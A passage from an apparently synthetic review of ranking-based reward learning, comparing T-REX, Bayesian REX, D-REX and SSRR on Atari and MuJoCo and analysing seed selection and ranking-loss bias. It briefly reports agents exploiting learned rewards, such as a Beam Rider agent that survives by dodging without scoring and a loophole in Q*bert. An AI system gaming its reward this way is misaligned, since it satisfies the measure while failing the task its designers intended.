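| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, 2019 | 2020, ranking loss only | 2020, all training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
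| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 879; 1,843 | 3,817; 4,276 | 5,505; 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 393; 420 | 390; 410 | 391; 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 450; 570 | 473; 479 | 488; 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 967; 571 | 675; 671 | 735; 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,438; 1,440 | 1,482; 1,396 | 1,119; 961 |

Of these 30 Bayesian REX scores, 28 are above the best demonstration. The exceptions are one score in Beam Rider and one in Seaquest. This is good evidence that the 12 demonstrations and their ranking contain enough information to outperform the demonstrations, at least with PPO and these five games. The scores share demonstrations, and many share features, so they are not 30 independent tests.

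The scores also depend heavily on details unrelated to the ranking. In Enduro, two rewards from the same set of samples led to scores of 488 and 135. In Seaquest, the 2019 version easily beat the best demonstration with the average reward but scored below it with the most probable one. A difference of this size between T-REX and another method would be weak evidence that either was better.

Breakout is the exception, with all six scores between 390 and 420, nearly twice T-REX's 221. The 2019 version reused T-REX's features, so those features were already good enough for a score of about 400. Either the final weights or the sigmoid must have lowered T-REX's score, or its three PPO runs were unlucky. Training PPO on the original reward without the sigmoid would help separate these explanations, but neither paper reports that test.

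Beam Rider's scores varied the most in the table, from 879 to 5,870. Brown and colleagues report that in this game, an agent trained with an early version of Bayesian REX learned to press left and right repeatedly, which kept its ship between two of the enemies' lines of fire. It survived for a long time but averaged only 2.2 points in the first 2,000 steps, while a PPO agent trained on the true score averaged 2,135. They don't say whether this was the version published in 2019, but similar behavior would explain that version's low scores.

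High scores in Beam Rider don't show that the learned reward captured the purpose of the game either, because an agent rewarded only for staying alive scored 5,584. Bayesian REX dropped the sigmoid but kept some incentive to survive. Its 2020 version accepts only rewards that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a predicted return of at least zero, so the average reward per step in that demonstration can't be negative. In the 2,000-step comparison, the 2020 policy had nearly twice the predicted return of the PPO agent trained on the true score, but it scored 649 points, less than a third of the PPO agent's score.

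In two further variants, Brown and colleagues left the ranking loss out of the feature training and used it only for the final weights. Both policies scored 0 in Enduro, under 200 in Beam Rider, and a little under 400 in Space Invaders, well below the best Space Invaders demonstration. Scores in Breakout and Seaquest hardly fell. The ranking loss was therefore useful for learning the features as well as for weighting them.

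The other variant trained on whole games instead of snippets and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It scored 7,243 in Beam Rider, but only 53 in Breakout, 112 in Enduro, 0 in Seaquest and 388 in Space Invaders. This suggests that snippets helped in Breakout and Space Invaders, although dropout could also have lowered the scores.

Both Bayesian REX papers compare their scores with T-REX's published ones and count Bayesian REX as the winner in three of five games. The appendix to the 2020 paper shows that this result is fragile. If scores from the five retrained T-REX networks replace the published ones, the better of the two Bayesian REX policies still wins three games, but not the same three. It keeps its win in Breakout, loses its wins in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, and gains wins in Enduro and Seaquest.

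### The same loss on rankings made with noise

D-REX tests T-REX's loss on automatically generated rankings. Brown and colleagues cloned a policy from one demonstration in each of two MuJoCo tasks and from ten in each of seven Atari games. For each task, they ran the cloned policy 100 times with different amounts of noise and ranked the noisier runs lower. These rankings don't depend on the true return, which removes an advantage T-REX had in most of its own experiments.

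The method beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. For Atari, the paper reports an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration, excluding Q*bert because of its loophole. That average includes a 226% gain in Beam Rider and a 168% loss in Pong, where a percentage means little because scores can be negative. In the other four games, the method gained between 11% and 85%, much less than T-REX gained in Breakout or Enduro.

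One reason may be that noise produces a different kind of failure. T-REX's demonstrations came from an agent that was learning, so the better ones could show skills that the worse ones lacked. In D-REX, the best run is roughly as good as the cloned policy, and the others are the same policy made worse by random actions. The ranking can show which behaviors those actions disrupt, but it contains no examples of the demonstrator improving.

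Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) reran D-REX as a baseline for a new method in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*. They generated their own demonstrations with partly trained PPO agents and reported the average of three seeds, whereas Brown and colleagues had reported the best of three. The MuJoCo scores in this table are true returns, not distances.

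| Task | Best demonstration, original | D-REX, best of three seeds | Best demonstration, rerun | D-REX rerun, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,092 | 4,675 ± 1,678 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 230 | 234 ± 157 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | – | – |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 20 | 1.3 ± 14.0 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 875 | 21,934 ± 8,230 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 780 | 773 ± 26 |
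| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 880 | 806 ± 189 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | 1,129 | 1,724 ± 401 |
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 1,319 | 1,316 ± 82 |

In the rerun, D-REX beat the best demonstration in four of eight tasks, well below the earlier eight of nine, and its margin in Breakout was only 4 points. Three of the four failures were close, and reporting the best seed would probably have reversed them. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between seeds, the best of three seeds should average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. That gives roughly 795 in Seaquest, 966 in Space Invaders and 1,385 in Hopper, all above the best demonstration. Pong would reach about 13, below the best demonstration's 20.

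By that estimate, the rerun would have succeeded in seven of the eight tasks and failed only in Pong, almost exactly the original pattern. The estimate is rough because Li and colleagues don't say what the ± figures measure. If the figures include variation between games played by the same policy, the seeds differed less than the estimate assumes and the correction should be smaller. Still, the difference between the two papers' results probably has more to do with which seed they report than with how D-REX performs. The original T-REX scores on Atari also came from the best seed, so the same caution applies to their smaller gains.

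Li and colleagues also tested a version that kept the ranking loss but replaced the reward network. T-REX and D-REX score each observation separately, though an Atari observation includes four screen images. The replacement was a transformer that took in 20 steps at once on Atari, including the agent's actions, and could score each step in light of the others. It beat the best demonstration in seven of eight tasks, again averaged over three seeds. In Pong, it scored 19.8, compared with 1.3 for D-REX and 20 for the best demonstration.

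This makes it unlikely that the ranking loss caused D-REX's failure in Pong, since more context or the addition of actions was apparently enough to learn a useful reward from the same kind of ranking. It doesn't show why T-REX failed in Pong, because the demonstrator in the rerun won by an average of 15 points, while T-REX's demonstrations were all defeats in which a long game was a sign of better play.

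### Does the loss put the wrong distance between demonstrations?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) criticize the loss most directly, in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. They argue that a ranking loss ignores how much better one run is than another and so gives the learned reward the wrong shape. Their argument is about D-REX, but T-REX uses the same loss and also ignores the size of the differences.

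Suppose three runs have predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, with the first ranked best and the third worst. Hold r₁ and r₃ fixed and let training choose r₂. Only two terms of the loss depend on r₂:

−log P(first beats second) − log P(second beats third).

Raising r₂ lowers the second term but increases the first. The two effects balance when the two probabilities are equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each probability depends only on a difference in returns, so

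r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃, or r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2.

The middle run therefore ends up halfway between the others, however good it really is. Chen and colleagues point out that runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise would get the same spacing as runs with 0%, 1% and 100%, although a policy should perform almost as well with 1% noise as with none. For the corridor robot, runs of 2, 3 and 9 metres would get the same spacing as runs of 2, 5.5 and 9.

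The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but T-REX doesn't quite meet them. The theorem assumes that training can set each run's return freely. T-REX's reward network has to add up rewards for individual states, and runs share many kinds of state. If the corridor robot's reward is a weight times its speed, runs of 2, 3 and 9 metres get returns in the ratio 2 to 3 to 9, and training can't move the middle return halfway between the other two. Training on snippets also reduces the bias, because two demonstrations of similar quality contain many similar snippets, which limits how far apart the network can put them. The bias should therefore be strongest when a flexible network can tell the runs apart by features that have little to do with quality.

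Chen and colleagues measured how noise affects performance by adding it to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve as the noise increased. A fitted S-shaped curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the spacing they attribute to D-REX.

Their alternative, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), first runs an existing imitation method called AIRL, which learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. SSRR adds different amounts of noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward and fits a curve to those scores. It then trains a new reward network so that each run's predicted return matches the curve. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise while AIRL is training, so that the rough reward is trained on more bad behaviour.

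SSRR changes both D-REX's loss and its source of noisy runs. Chen and colleagues tested each loss with each source, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true returns, averaged over five repeats.

| Robot | Runs from a cloned policy, ranking loss | Runs from a cloned policy, SSRR | Runs from Noisy-AIRL, ranking loss | Runs from Noisy-AIRL, SSRR |
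|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, results depended almost entirely on the source of the runs. Both losses failed on runs from the cloned policy and worked well on runs from Noisy-AIRL. On HalfCheetah, SSRR had only a modest advantage with either source. The evidence that the ranking loss is at fault therefore comes mainly from Ant, where it did very badly on the same runs from which SSRR learned an almost perfect reward.

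(The paper's introduction gives D-REX a correlation of 0.797 on Hopper, not −0.023. The higher figure matches the table's result for the ranking loss on runs from ordinary AIRL.)

*Aux-AIRL*, a 2021 workshop paper by Cui, Liu and colleagues, examined why SSRR succeeds. According to Li and colleagues' summary, it found that the reward extrapolates mainly because training forces it to score noisier runs lower, and that the exact form of the reward function matters less. If so, the order of the runs matters more than their spacing, and T-REX's loss supplies the order. The paper isn't an independent defence of T-REX, because Niekum, one of T-REX's inventors, is a co-author. Cui and colleagues describe the work as ongoing.

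Results for trained policies are consistent with a view between the two positions. The table shows true returns from the original SSRR experiments and the later rerun.

| Robot | Best demonstration, SSRR paper | D-REX | SSRR | Best demonstration, rerun | D-REX rerun | SSRR rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 1,129 | 1,724 | 1,991 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | 1,319 | 1,316 | 1,477 |
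| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | – | – | – |

Chen and colleagues found that SSRR scored about twice as high as D-REX. When Li and colleagues reran the comparison, SSRR's advantage was only 15% on HalfCheetah and 12% on Hopper, which is small compared with the variation between runs. They also found higher correlations for SSRR than for D-REX, at 0.986 against 0.900 on HalfCheetah and 0.822 against 0.412 on Hopper. A better correlation evidently doesn't guarantee a much better policy, which is a reason for caution in interpreting T-REX's extrapolation plots.

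Information about the spacing between runs can still help. The full method of Li and colleagues adds a second loss that places runs further apart when their noise levels differ more. With the same transformer, this loss raised the HalfCheetah score from 1,898 to 4,960 and the Hopper score from 1,421 to 2,073. The version without it, which used only the order of the runs, had already beaten the best demonstration on both robots.

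The SSRR experiments also support T-REX, although they were meant to show the weakness of its loss. D-REX beat the best demonstration on all three robots, even though the researchers running it were proposing a rival method. They trained the policies with Soft Actor-Critic instead of PPO, so the learned rewards can work with another reinforcement learning algorithm. However, Chen and colleagues trained five rewards per method and chose the one that correlated best with the true reward, which a real user could not do.

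The Ant result is the most striking of the three because T-REX had failed badly on its second set of Ant demonstrations. If Gymnasium's reward values apply here, with at most 1,000 points for posture and 20 per metre, a return of 2,185 means the robot covered at least 59 metres, compared with 7 for T-REX. The ranking loss can therefore teach Ant to walk, so the earlier failure more likely came from those demonstrations, the control penalty or the policy training than from the task being generally unlearnable from rankings.

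### Other tasks and training methods

T-REX's loss has also worked in other people's code. DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, includes a version of T-REX that scored 200 on Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, using demonstrations that scored around −50. By convention, 200 points counts as solving the game. But Lunar Lander is much easier than most of the tasks in the original paper, so this result has little bearing on the Atari scores.

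In TROFI, Sestini and colleagues combined T-REX's loss with stored data. The learned reward clearly helped on HalfCheetah but made little difference in a 3D video game.
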